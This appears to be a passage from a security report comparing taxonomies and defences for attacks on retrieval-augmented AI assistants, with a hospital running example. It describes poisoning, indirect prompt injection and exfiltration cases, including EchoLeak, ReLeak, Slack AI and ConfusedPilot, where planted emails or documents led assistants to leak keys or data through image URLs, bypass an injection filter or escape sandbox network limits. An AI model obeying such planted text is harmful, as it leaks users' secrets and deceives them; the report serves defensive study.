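The five classes and the four surfaces each cover something the other leaves out. SLOT excludes system prompt theft because that attack does not depend on external documents. The five classes do not include tampering with the retriever. In the TrojanRAG attack, a compromised retriever behaves normally until a query contains a chosen trigger, then returns the attacker's text. If the hospital downloaded such a retriever, the attacker would not fit the usual description of either a client or a collector.

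### What can the paper counts show?

The table understates how much research there is on attacks in the context, because Xu and colleagues count each paper once, at the first point where its attack acts. A planted instruction has to enter the knowledge base before it can enter the context, so this rule puts most such attacks in the first row. Xu and colleagues name five papers in that row whose attacks also work through the context, by carrying instructions or harmful material or by making the model refuse. Including them would raise the count for the context from one to six.

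They place only one paper in the context, the work by Greshake and colleagues that introduced indirect prompt injection. That placement is debatable, because an attacker who leaves instructions on a web page also acts before retrieval. The paper entered the collection through citation tracking rather than the main search, so the count would have been zero with the main search alone.

The rows also don't measure how well researchers have covered each attack. The row with 42 attacks has only four defences, but many defences in the second and third rows are meant to limit the damage from documents planted before retrieval. In these counts, researchers more often try to contain a planted document than to keep it out.

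The selection of papers also limits the conclusions. Xu and colleagues found 552 eligible works, from which experts chose 132 that contributed something distinct, such as a new mechanism or setting, then added three from citations. Ten papers on unusual attacks could therefore all be included, even though ten similar papers on one attack might be reduced to one. The counts also don't measure how often criminals use an attack or how much damage it does.

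Poisoning and related attacks before retrieval make up 31% of the 135 selected works, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* independently puts data poisoning at 28.4% of the literature it charts. The two surveys define their categories differently, so the comparison is rough, but both find poisoning to be the most studied area.

Only two of the selected defences are labelled as targeting broad effects, and both protect private information, so none is mainly designed to stop poisoning across a whole range of future questions.

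### A defence at each layer

#### Before retrieval

Two of the four defences in this layer record where information came from, and the other two are used to investigate after something has gone wrong. RAGForensics, one of the latter, uses a language model to trace a bad answer back to the stored passages that caused it. The hospital could use it to find and delete the forged report, but only after someone had noticed the wrong date.

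#### At retrieval

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) presents RAGDefender, which looks for groups of unusually similar passages among the search results. Attackers who plant several passages for one question often make them alike, so the passages form a cluster that RAGDefender can remove. In a test on Natural Questions with ten planted passages for every genuine one, it reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 18%. An attack such as CorruptRAG, which plants only one passage, would probably be harder to find this way because a single passage forms no cluster.

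*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) instead selects a large group of documents that do not contradict one another. An attacker who knows this can plant a hedged answer. In the hospital example, a report that gives the date as "4 March or 9 January" would not clearly contradict d1. When the planted document ranked first, hedging raised its chance of selection from 61.4% to 72.4%. Accuracy did not fall, however, because hedging also makes a false answer less damaging.

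#### In the context and the answer

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe as the first defence of its kind with a mathematical guarantee, keeps retrieved passages apart. One version works as follows:

1. The system divides the retrieved passages into small groups.
2. The model answers the question separately from each group, so a planted passage can affect only its own group's answer.
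3. The system counts the keywords in those answers, counting each keyword at most once per answer.
4. The model writes the final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the passages.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, puts each in its own group, and gets the answer "4 March" from six of them. An attacker who replaces one passage can at most lower that count to five and give the false date "9 January" a count of one. If a keyword needs a count of three to reach the final step, the system discards the false date.

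The guarantee covers every possible planted passage, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. For a given question, let a be the correct answer, r′ an answer produced under attack, and M a score for the quality of r′. The system is robust at level τ if:

$$M(r', a) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } r' \text{ that the attacker could cause}$$

When M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the researchers can prove that τ = 1. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly, with no guarantee. The 38% is a lower bound. An attack would not necessarily succeed on the other 62%, because the system gets some of those questions wrong anyway and its answers to others might survive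 an attack even though no proof exists. In tests with actual poisoning and prompt injection attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

The main experiments allow one malicious passage among ten. Xiang and colleagues note that useful genuine passages must outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person could not work out the answer from the passages alone. This assumption is much more likely to hold for a web search about a famous event than for a search for the hospital's repair date. Only d1 contains the true date, so a single planted report would produce a tie.

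A newer method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), also combines passages so that one can prove how far planted text can shift the meaning of the result. It requires a minimum level of accuracy too, because a system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. It focuses on poisoned text, not prompt injection.

#### Confidentiality

The basic defence in this layer is to search only the documents that the user is allowed to read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* warns that a model may still infer a secret by combining documents that are harmless separately. For example, if a manager is allowed to see a ward's total salary bill and the salaries of everyone on the ward except one nurse, the assistant can work out that nurse's salary by subtraction, without retrieving the nurse's personnel file.

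The survey describes a stricter protocol that checks permissions again between retrieval and generation. It removes details the user isn't allowed to see, such as a name or a trade secret, from documents the user can otherwise read. This limits what the model can combine, but in the salary example the manager is allowed to see every figure, so the hospital would need a rule about combining them.

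### When layers fail together

Using several layers of defence can make up for the weaknesses of each one. If three defences each missed 20% of planted documents, and did so independently, only 0.8% would get past all three. More would get through if the same trick worked against every layer.

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built such a system. The first layer screens documents as they enter the knowledge base, the second reorders search results by how trustworthy they seem, and the third compares answers from three language models made by different companies. The researchers tested the system with PoisonedRAG's planted documents on the full Natural Questions collection.

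| Attack | Collection | No defence | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | Natural Questions | 79% | 1% |
| Attack adapted to the defence | Natural Questions | 56% | 62% |
| Attack adapted to the defence | HotpotQA | 86% | 85% |

The attacker adapted the attack by no longer copying the user's question into the document and by giving the document a plausible title. The false text stayed the same, and the attacker did not need access to the retriever. These simple changes got all 500 test documents past the first layer.

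The other two layers then gave almost no protection because they relied on the same retrieved passages. The three models came from different companies, but they all read the same poisoned context and tended to make the same mistake. In one setting, their agreement reached 0.96 while the attack success rate approached 99%, so an operator who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted wrong answers. RobustRAG avoids this problem by showing passages to the model separately. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that this isolation matters more than using models from different companies.

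They had also expected the later layers to work as long as poisoned passages made up less than half of those retrieved. The measured limits on three collections were 21%, 25% and 56%. One planted passage out of five retrieved is 20%, which is close to the limit on two of the collections.

These results make it especially important to test defences against attackers who know how they work, but Xu and colleagues found that few studies do this. Bodea and colleagues, whose search ended in July 2025, found no experiments on how well privacy defences work in sequence.

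### How ControlNET detects an attack

Yao and colleagues drew up the five classes for ControlNET, a firewall that examines activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. A malicious query should produce activations unlike those of the user's normal queries.

The firewall first collects earlier legitimate queries from each client, called anchors. It then measures how far a new query q is from them:

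$$\text{ASI}(q) = \sum_{j} \left\lVert h(q) - h(q_j) \right\rVert^{2}$$

Here $h(q)$ is the list of activations for the new query at one layer of the model, $q_j$ is an anchor, and ASI stands for "activation shift index". If the list had only two numbers, an accountant's anchors might be at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). A new query at (1, 1.5) would have an index of 1.75, and one at (5, 4) would have an index of 63. The firewall accepts queries below a threshold and flags those above it. Yao and colleagues describe the index as a mean, but their formula is a sum, so doubling the number of anchors would roughly double every score and require a new threshold.

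They tested the firewall with three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. They used their hospital dataset for unauthorised access, and two general question sets (MS MARCO and HotpotQA) and a financial one (FinQA) for the other classes. In the table, accuracy is the share of inputs that the firewall classified correctly.

| Class | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 0.950–0.985 | 0.949–0.985 |
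| Data exfiltration | 0.984–0.996 | 0.990–0.996 |
| Unauthorised access | 0.909–0.915 | 0.670–0.723 |
| Knowledge poisoning | 0.915–0.997 | 0.858–0.997 |
| Conversation hijacking | 0.967–0.999 | 0.924–0.997 |

The paper's summary of these results is slightly too favourable. It puts the AUROC for exfiltration and hijacking above 0.990, but exfiltration scored only 0.984 to 0.987 on FinQA, and hijacking 0.967 to 0.981 on MS MARCO. It also states that every AUROC exceeds 0.909, but 0.909 is the lowest value. Only three of the 39 results are for unauthorised access, so that class has little effect on the average accuracy of 0.947. Weighting each class equally lowers the average to about 0.913.

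For unauthorised access, the firewall misclassified roughly three inputs in ten. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between documents for different roles. This similarity probably explains the lower AUROC, but not all of the loss in accuracy. If permitted and forbidden queries were equally common and their scores followed bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.91 would allow an accuracy of about 0.83 at the best threshold. The firewall's threshold may therefore have suited the hospital data poorly.

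Yao and colleagues also compared ControlNET with three existing defences. Its AUROC was 0.978 to 0.985, against 0.872 to 0.897 for the best alternative. The other two scored below 0.35, worse than guessing, but they are instructions meant to stop a model from obeying an attack, so AUROC is a strange way to judge them. ControlNET's three scores are identical to its scores for reconnaissance on HotpotQA, so the comparison may be weak evidence about the other four classes.

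When the firewall detects an attack, a second component adjusts the model's activations to steer it away from a harmful answer. In the reported tests of this component, ordinary answers mostly stayed good, but the tests did not measure how often the adjustment prevents a leak or a false answer.

### What happens when the attacker changes a few words?

Yao and colleagues repeated their tests after replacing five words in each query with synonyms. For unauthorised access, poisoning and hijacking, the AUROC changed by less than 0.005, apart from one change of 0.04. For reconnaissance it changed by up to 0.05. For exfiltration it fell by more than 0.1 in every experiment, although this class had the highest average score in the original test.

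They suggest that the detector relied on particular names in the exfiltration prompts. Another of their results fits this explanation. On HotpotQA, the detector worked best on the model's earliest layers, where its AUROC for reconnaissance was 0.99 at the first layer, compared with 0.94 at the last. Early layers stay close to the original words, so the detector may partly be recognising vocabulary.

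Synonym replacement is also a weak test, because it does not search for wording that the detector will miss. A more capable attacker could ask ordinary questions instead of using suspicious prompts, as IKEA and RAGCrawler do. The high scores for exfiltration may not apply to those attacks.

### Why wording cannot settle a question of permission

Better training might make the firewall less sensitive to synonyms, but it could not make unauthorised access detectable from wording alone, because the same request for the hospital's revenue is allowed from an accountant but not from a doctor. If half of the people who send that request are accountants and half are doctors, a detector that checks only the text cannot be right on that request more than half the time.

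ControlNET's anchors help with this. In the hospital data, queries from different roles formed separate clusters, so a doctor's request for revenue data should fall outside the doctors' cluster. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the firewall controls access by topic and cannot filter individual words. It could therefore have trouble restricting a nurse to the notes of patients on one ward, because questions about patients on the next ward would cover the same topics.

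The firewall would probably also accept a request for revenue from an accountant who had moved to logistics and no longer had permission to see it, because the request would look like that person's earlier, legitimate ones.

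## How do other taxonomies divide the same attacks?

Yao and colleagues sorted attacks for a firewall, which blocks each query or document or lets it through. Other researchers and standards bodies designed their schemes for different decisions, so they divide the same attacks by who the attacker is, what harm results, how far the break-in has progressed or how urgently an organisation should act. Two organisations can therefore describe the same incident in terms that seem to refer to different attacks.

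### By attacker

Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers instead of attacks. Their four types depend on whether the attacker can see inside the system and whether the attacker already knows something about the generator's training data or the knowledge base.

| | No prior knowledge of the data | Some prior knowledge of the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Can only send queries and read answers** | Unaware Observer | Aware Observer |
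| **Can inspect at least part of the models** | Unaware Insider | Aware Insider |

In the hospital, a visitor is an Unaware Observer, and the former employee who remembers the wording of d5 is an Aware Observer. A contractor who maintains the retriever but has never read the documents is an Unaware Insider.

The Unaware Observer is the weakest type and the Aware Insider the strongest. Arzanipour and colleagues do not rank the other two, because their relative strength depends on the attack. Remembering d5 helps an attacker write a query that retrieves it, while having a copy of the retriever helps an attacker design a planted document that the retriever will score highly.

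The grid leaves out whether an attacker can write to the knowledge base, although the same paper defines poisoning as adding documents. A supplier who plants a false repair date but knows nothing about the models or the other documents would be an Unaware Observer like the visitor, even though only the supplier can poison the system. A third yes-or-no question, about write access, would separate the two and give eight types.

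Some of the boundaries between categories are also unclear. An "insider" need not be an employee, because anyone can download a public retriever and inspect its parameters. An outsider who knows nothing about the knowledge base at first can learn most of its contents during the attack by copying them with RAGCrawler.

In membership inference, the attacker holds a document and wants to know whether the knowledge base contains it. An analyst can't tell which type of observer the attacker was without knowing the answer. If the knowledge base contains the document, the attacker already knew part of its contents and was an Aware Observer; otherwise, the attacker may have been an Unaware Observer.

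### By harm

Tran and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker wants to damage the accuracy of the answers, their fairness or the privacy of the data. They then separate targeted attacks, which aim at a chosen question or secret, from untargeted ones. They classify defences separately, by pipeline stage, because an operator has to intervene at a particular stage.

Fairness is the unusual category, covering attacks that create or widen differences in how the system treats groups of people, such as men and women. In BRRA, the attacker plants plausible but biased documents, then plants more documents based on the biased answers that result. In BiasRAG, the attacker instead tampers with the part of the retriever that converts queries into embeddings, so that it associates certain queries with biased ideas about a group.

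The five-class scheme would probably count BRRA as knowledge poisoning, but the usual test for poisoning could miss it. Suppose that, after an attack, the hospital's assistant suggests a specialist for 60% of men and 40% of women with identical symptoms. Each answer might look reasonable on its own and contain no false statements. The hospital would find the problem only by comparing answers across the two groups.

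Sorting by harm can put one method in several places. The table shows where the survey discusses each method. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a trigger appears.

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting false or biased documents | Yes | Yes | |
| Planting instructions | Yes | | |
| Installing a backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sending queries | | | Yes |

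An empty cell doesn't mean the attack is impossible. The planted email that made GPT-4o send out login keys was an attack on privacy that used an instruction. The backdoor in the privacy column comes from Peng and colleagues (2025), who added it while fine-tuning a model. Trigger prompts then made the model leak retrieved documents, with success rates of up to 94%.

Within targeted attacks on accuracy, the survey separates poisoning from hijacking by mechanism, much as the evidence-only test does. It describes planted text as "misleading evidence" in poisoning and as a carrier of instructions in prompt injection. It doesn't list availability as an attack objective, so a document that makes the assistant refuse to answer would have to count as an attack on accuracy.

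Some placements could mislead readers. The survey lists PoisonedRAG as a white-box attack, but this is true only of the version that optimises its wording against the retriever. The version that copies the question needs no access to the retriever and worked just as well on Natural Questions. A reader looking for attacks that an outsider could carry out might therefore miss one of the most important.

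*ConfusedPilot* is similarly hard to classify. Tran and colleagues classify it under privacy because Microsoft's Copilot exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document. But *ConfusedPilot* also covers planted documents that corrupt the answers other employees get, which is an attack on accuracy.

### By step in an intrusion

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. It has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different points in an intrusion, such as getting in or avoiding detection. Each tactic includes techniques for achieving that aim. The entries on poisoning and content crafting in MITRE D3FEND are ATLAS techniques.

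Six techniques deal specifically with RAG.

| Technique | Tactic | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Reconnaissance | The attacker learns that the assistant indexes a manufacturer's public manuals |
| Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource Development | The attacker writes a false page that should match questions about scanners |
| RAG Poisoning | Persistence | The attacker gets the page into the index |
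| False RAG Entry Injection | Defense Evasion | Part of the page imitates a separate repair log |
| RAG Databases | Collection | The attacker prompts the assistant to retrieve internal documents |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | Credential Access | The attacker finds a password in an old IT note |

The first four could all be part of one poisoning attack. ATLAS classifies poisoning as persistence (keeping a foothold) because a planted page can affect answers until someone removes it.

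False entry injection has no counterpart among the five classes. The attacker adds text to an ordinary document so that the model will mistake the added text for a second document, which may have its own title, author and date. If the supplier's page contained an imitation of the technician's log with a false date, the model might treat that date as the technician's. Staff who searched the index for the fake log to delete it would find no entry for it, because it exists only as part of the supplier's page. The index would still correctly show that the supplier provided the page, so a check on the page's origin could catch an attack that fools the model.

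ATLAS also records complete attacks as sequences of steps. One record describes how researchers used an email to make Copilot send out confidential data. It has 12 steps under eight tactics, three of them preparations made before the researchers sent anything. This attack would be hard to place in the five-class scheme, because a planted instruction hijacked the assistant and the result was data theft. ATLAS lists the two as separate steps.

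In the standard order of tactics, execution comes before persistence. This suits an ordinary break-in, where an attacker runs a program and then leaves something behind. The Copilot record reverses the order because a planted instruction has to be in storage before the model can retrieve it and act on it.

The catalogue lists system prompts twice, with learning the prompt under Discovery and extracting it under Exfiltration. Under Discovery, the attacker wants to understand the system and get around its safeguards, while under Exfiltration, the attacker wants to steal the prompt as valuable property. The attacker may do the same thing in both cases, but MITRE rates the maturity of the first technique as "demonstrated" and the second as only "feasible". An analyst who looked up only the second entry would underestimate how well established the attack is.

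### Two meanings of "reconnaissance"

Reconnaissance in the five-class scheme means querying the system, which only partly overlaps with its meaning in MITRE's catalogue. There, it can be active or passive, and includes reading research papers, company blogs and public documentation.

| What the attacker does | MITRE ATLAS | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads public documentation to find out what the assistant indexes | Reconnaissance | No class |
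| Questions the assistant to find out what it indexes | Reconnaissance | Probably reconnaissance |
| Gets the assistant to reveal its system prompt | Discovery or Exfiltration | Reconnaissance |

The difference comes from what each scheme is meant to describe. ATLAS covers an intrusion from the planning stage, so it includes work that never touches the victim's system. It generally uses the Discovery category for what an attacker learns after getting in. Yao and colleagues start with a client who is already sending queries, and their firewall detects nothing earlier.

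It is hard to say when an attacker has "got in" to a public chatbot, because everyone has access from the start. For example, researchers probed Google's Gemini through its normal interfaces to learn how it chose and ran its agents, and MITRE recorded this as reconnaissance.

Operators who compare products or reports need to know which meaning of "reconnaissance" each one uses. ControlNET's reconnaissance scores measure how well it detects suspicious queries. They don't cover an attacker who reads on the hospital's website that the assistant uses a certain manufacturer's manuals. The hospital could make this kind of reconnaissance harder only by publishing less.

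### By priority

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes ranked lists of security risks. OWASP (2026) describes its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* as a guide for developers, system architects and security teams. Hundreds of experts contributed to the list, and OWASP checked their ranking against records of real incidents.

The table lists the categories as they appear in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, with 2025 ranks from a comparison by the security company Invicti. The last column gives the closest of the five classes, judged mainly by the categories' names.

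| 2026 rank | Category | 2025 rank | Closest of the five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Conversation hijacking |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Data exfiltration, unauthorised access |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | None |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | None |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Knowledge poisoning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | None |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Knowledge poisoning |
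| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | Reconnaissance, data exfiltration |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Unauthorised access |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | None |

Hidden context exposure is broader than the category it replaced. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* says that hidden context includes the system prompt, text retrieved from a knowledge base and descriptions of the tools that a model can use. The category therefore covers both reconnaissance and exfiltration. Grouping them is useful in some ways because an attack like the one by Agarwal and colleagues can expose instructions and documents in the same answer, but the hospital would still need different remedies for each.

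Vector and embedding weaknesses is the category most closely tied to retrieval. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which covers the 2025 edition, mentions the risks that the system gives retrieved information to unauthorised users and that it confuses one user's context with another's. Invicti reports that the category's scope did not change in 2026.

These categories overlap considerably. If a visitor obtains the nurse's home address, an analyst could classify the attack as sensitive information disclosure because the address is private, hidden context exposure because it came from the model's context, or vector and embedding weaknesses because the search ignored permissions. The first category describes the harm, the second where the model read the text, and the third the faulty component. This overlap is a drawback in a classification but matters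 less in a list of things to fix.

The category numbers are also ambiguous without a year. LLM07 meant system prompt leakage in 2025 and means misinformation in 2026, while LLM08 changed from vector and embedding weaknesses to hidden context exposure. A hospital that logged incidents by number alone could see its LLM07 count rise only because the category had changed.

A risk can rank low on the list and still be serious for a RAG system, because the list covers all applications built on language models. Suppose 40% of applications use retrieval, and a weakness in retrieval scores 8 out of 10 for those applications and 0 for the rest. Its average score is 3.2, so it ranks below a risk that scores 5 everywhere. The hospital's assistant uses retrieval, so the relevant score there is 8.

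Rank doesn't measure frequency either. Prompt injection ranked first although organisations have recorded relatively few incidents of it (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026).

### NIST's common vocabulary

The NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on machine learning in general, including systems that only classify or predict. Its taxonomy, the source of the definitions of white-box and black-box attacks given earlier, arranges attacks in a hierarchy by the kind of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

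According to the OECD's summary, the goals correspond to the property under attack: availability, integrity or privacy. For generative AI, the taxonomy also covers supply chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents. It gives possible defences for each category, along with their limitations.

Because it covers so much, the taxonomy is less detailed about RAG than the five classes are. It is mainly useful as a shared reference. The 2025 edition added an index so that other documents can cite individual attacks and defences precisely, and Vassilev hopes this will help companies build products that check compliance. A hospital could cite the index in a contract to specify which attacks a supplier must test for.

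### Three attacks in six schemes

The table shows how each scheme classifies three attacks. In the membership probe, an attacker asks questions to find out whether a patient's record is in the knowledge base. PoisonedRAG plants false passages, and HijackRAG plants instructions.

Tran and colleagues explicitly classify membership inference and PoisonedRAG, and Yao and colleagues use HijackRAG as their example of hijacking. The other entries are this report's inferences from each scheme's definitions or category names, and some are debatable.

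| Scheme | Membership probe | PoisonedRAG | HijackRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes | Data exfiltration, with a poor fit | Knowledge poisoning | Conversation hijacking |
| Arzanipour and colleagues | Observer, aware or unaware | Unaware Observer, or Unaware Insider with a copy of the retriever | Same as PoisonedRAG |
| Tran and colleagues | Privacy, targeted | Accuracy, targeted, by poisoning | Accuracy, targeted, by prompt injection |
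| MITRE ATLAS | Exfiltration or Reconnaissance | Resource Development, then Persistence | Resource Development, Persistence, then Execution |
| OWASP 2026 | Sensitive information disclosure | Data and model poisoning, misinformation, or vector and embedding weaknesses | Prompt injection |
| NIST | Privacy | Integrity | Integrity, by indirect prompt injection |

#### The membership probe

Schemes that classify attacks by harm agree on how to classify the probe, because the patient loses privacy however the attacker asks. In ATLAS, the classification depends on the attacker's purpose. If the attacker wants to know about the patient, the closest match is LLM Data Leakage, an Exfiltration technique that covers data sources connected to a model. If the attacker asks the same kind of question to find out whether the assistant indexes a public page that anyone can edit, the technique is Gather RAG-Indexed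 Targets.

ATLAS has a technique for membership inference, but it covers only training data. Filing the probe there would suggest that the hospital needs to remove a record's influence from a trained model, which may mean retraining the model, when it could simply delete the record from the index.

#### PoisonedRAG

PoisonedRAG fits the attacker grid worst, although it is easily recognisable as poisoning. The paper assumes an attacker who adds documents and cannot query the generator. The Observer label is wrong on both counts, because an Observer can send queries and has no stated ability to add documents.

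OWASP's three candidate categories again describe different things, here the method, the result and the component. With ATLAS, an analyst doesn't have to choose, and can record the poisoning under Persistence and the harm to users as a separate technique under Impact. In NIST's taxonomy, the attacker's goal is clear but the class of attack is uncertain. Indirect prompt injection seems the closest of the generative AI classes because the attacker works through retrieved text, even though a false passage need not contain an instruction.

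#### HijackRAG

Under Tran and colleagues' definitions, HijackRAG is an attack on accuracy, which is a slightly odd description of an answer that consists of an advertisement. The category can also change if the attacker edits one sentence. An attack that damages integrity by telling the model to print a slogan damages privacy if the planted instruction asks for personal details instead, even though the attacker, the route and most of the text are the same. Schemes that sort by route don't have this problem. SLOT, for example, puts both versions before retrieval, but it then groups them with false documents.

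### Which scheme suits which job?

The attacker grid is a good place to start a design review, provided that the reviewer adds write access. Before any attack has taken place, the hospital can list everyone who will deal with the assistant, such as visitors, clinicians, suppliers and contractors, and note what each can read, write and inspect. It can then use the five classes to consider what each person might try to do.

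ATLAS is better for recording an incident because it keeps the order of events and allows several labels, but it requires a lot of information. If the hospital knows only that the assistant gave the wrong repair date, it can record the harm but can't tell whether there was an attacker, let alone fill in 12 steps.

Someone comparing papers needs to match the attacker's objective, target and access before comparing success rates. Tran and colleagues' categories help with objective and target, and NIST's terms help with access. Even then, studies can differ in important ways that the labels don't cover. PoisonedRAG succeeded far more often in a study that allowed five planted passages per question than in one that allowed a single passage, but both results would have the same labels in Tran and colleagues' scheme.

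The OWASP list is the only one of the six that ranks risks, so it is the natural choice for setting priorities. The hospital should treat it as a checklist and reorder it for its own system. For an assistant that can't take actions, excessive agency (ranked third) poses little risk, less than a search that ignores permissions (ranked ninth).

### Would two analysts agree?

A scheme is useful for counting incidents only if different people apply it in the same way. Arzanipour and colleagues do not test this for their grid, nor do Yao and colleagues for their classes. Liu and colleagues reported high agreement, but only for their own categories, so their result does not show whether people apply ATLAS or the OWASP list consistently.

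Overlapping categories would make such a test hard to pass. Suppose two analysts must each choose one OWASP category for the nurse's address, and both find three categories equally suitable. If they choose at random, they will agree only a third of the time, even though neither has made a mistake. A rule for breaking ties, such as always choosing the category that matches the component that failed, would raise agreement without changing the categories.

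ATLAS needs a different measure, because each analyst produces a set of techniques instead of a single label. One option is to divide the number of techniques that both analysts chose by the number that either chose:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here A and B are the two analysts' sets. If each analyst lists 12 techniques for the Copilot attack and nine appear on both lists, there are 15 different techniques and J is 9/15, or 0.6. The analysts might still agree completely about the tactics, for instance if they chose different techniques for avoiding detection. A study should therefore report agreement on both techniques and tactics. It should also test whether analysts agree less when the incident report leaves out the attacker's purpose, since ATLAS uses that purpose to distinguish discovering a system prompt from stealing one.

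## Do the classes hold up in attacks on deployed products?

The Copilot attack that MITRE recorded in 12 steps is one of several in which security researchers have made a commercial assistant act against its own users. Such attacks are a harder test of the five classes than laboratory experiments, which usually measure only one kind of attack, chosen in advance. All the cases below are researchers' demonstrations, not known crimes.

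### Slack AI

Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack, answers a user's question from the private channels the user belongs to and from every public channel in the organisation's workspace, including those the user has never joined. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, an August 2024 disclosure by the security firm PromptArmor, describes how one member of a workspace could use this to steal a secret from another member's private channel. In the demonstration, the secret was an API key, which works like a password for software.

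| Step | Class |
|---|---|
| A user saves an API key in a private channel | None (ordinary use) |
| The attacker opens a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there | Conversation hijacking |
| The user asks Slack AI for the key, and the search returns both messages | None (the user may read both) |
| Slack AI follows the instruction and shows a false error message with a link that contains the key | Conversation hijacking takes effect |
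| The user clicks the link, which sends the key to the attacker's server | Data exfiltration by result, although the attacker sent no query |

Slack AI's answer cited only the user's message, when it should have cited the attacker's too. The attacker's message was also missing from the first page of search results, so the user would have had trouble tracing the link. In another version of the attack, the planted message made Slack AI show a phishing link to someone who asked for a colleague's messages. That version is only hijacking, because it leaks no stored data.

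Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient and replied that all members are supposed to be able to search public channels. This was true but did not answer the complaint, because the user was allowed to see both messages and even a perfect permission check on the search would have allowed both. Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor published its findings, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

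The attacker in the demonstration had to be a member of the workspace. On the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI also began to read uploaded files. PromptArmor had already finished its tests, but thought it highly likely that an attacker without an account could hide an instruction in a PDF, and that it would work if a user downloaded the file and uploaded it to Slack.

### EchoLeak and ReLeak

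Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from an employee's emails and files. Because it reads incoming email, anyone who knows the employee's address can add text to what it searches. Yao and colleagues assume that a collector has elevated privileges, but here the collector can be a stranger.

Researchers at Aim Labs exploited this in an attack called EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that they told Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished its patch in May. The attacker sent one email containing hidden instructions. Copilot then put private data from its context into the web address of an image, and the automatic request for that image carried the data to the attacker's server without the employee having to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack chained several bypasses, including one that evaded Microsoft's filter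 for injected instructions. Microsoft said that no attacker had obtained customer data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*.

The same team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks on Copilot on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. It had used AI agents to write and test the malicious emails. All three attacks begin as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot reads while handling an ordinary request. They differ in how the data gets out. The table gives the details, which come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

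| What Copilot did with the private data | What sent it to the attacker | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Put it in the web address of an image | Microsoft's search engine Bing, which fetched the image | 15 November |
| Put it in a web address inside a new Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file | A Microsoft background service that processes files | 11 November |
| Passed it to Python code | The code itself, which got around the network limits on Copilot's sandbox | 17 September |

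In terms of the five classes, the email hijacks the conversation and the result is data exfiltration, as with Slack AI. Cato knew of no affected customers. It reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, so Microsoft took between one and three and a half months to fix them.

After EchoLeak, Microsoft restricted the sites from which a browser could load images. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that the rule applied only to the browser, so the researchers had one of Microsoft's own services make the request. The earlier fix blocked one way of sending data out, but text in an email could still direct the assistant.

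The wording of the emails also matters for classification. Copilot refused a direct command but complied when the email presented the same action as a business requirement of the user's task. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues likewise found that false claims about the rules can redirect a model as effectively as orders. An analyst who expected hijacking to look like a command could have labelled the email as poisoning.

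### ConfusedPilot

The attacker in *ConfusedPilot* is an employee who can save files to a shared drive that Copilot searches. In the paper's example, a saleswoman at a fictional clothing company wants an executive to close a profitable region, so she writes a false sales report to compete with her manager's genuine one.

The false report was not enough by itself, because Copilot presented both sets of figures with a link to each report, and the executive would have noticed the conflict. When the saleswoman added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all others, Copilot used only the false figures. The attack therefore needed a single document that combined poisoning, to supply the false figures, with hijacking, to suppress the genuine report.

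Another added sentence stopped Copilot from citing the false report. Marking the report as confidential made Copilot refuse to discuss the region's sales, even though the genuine report was still available. Like a blocker document, this attack targets availability and fits none of the five classes.

For a limited time after a document was deleted, Copilot kept answering from a stored copy and gave a link that no longer worked. A saleswoman who deleted her report soon after Copilot had indexed it could still mislead the executive and leave little evidence. The same delay could expose a confidential file that its owner had shared by mistake and then withdrawn. The closest class for this exposure is unauthorised access, although nobody needs to plant anything.

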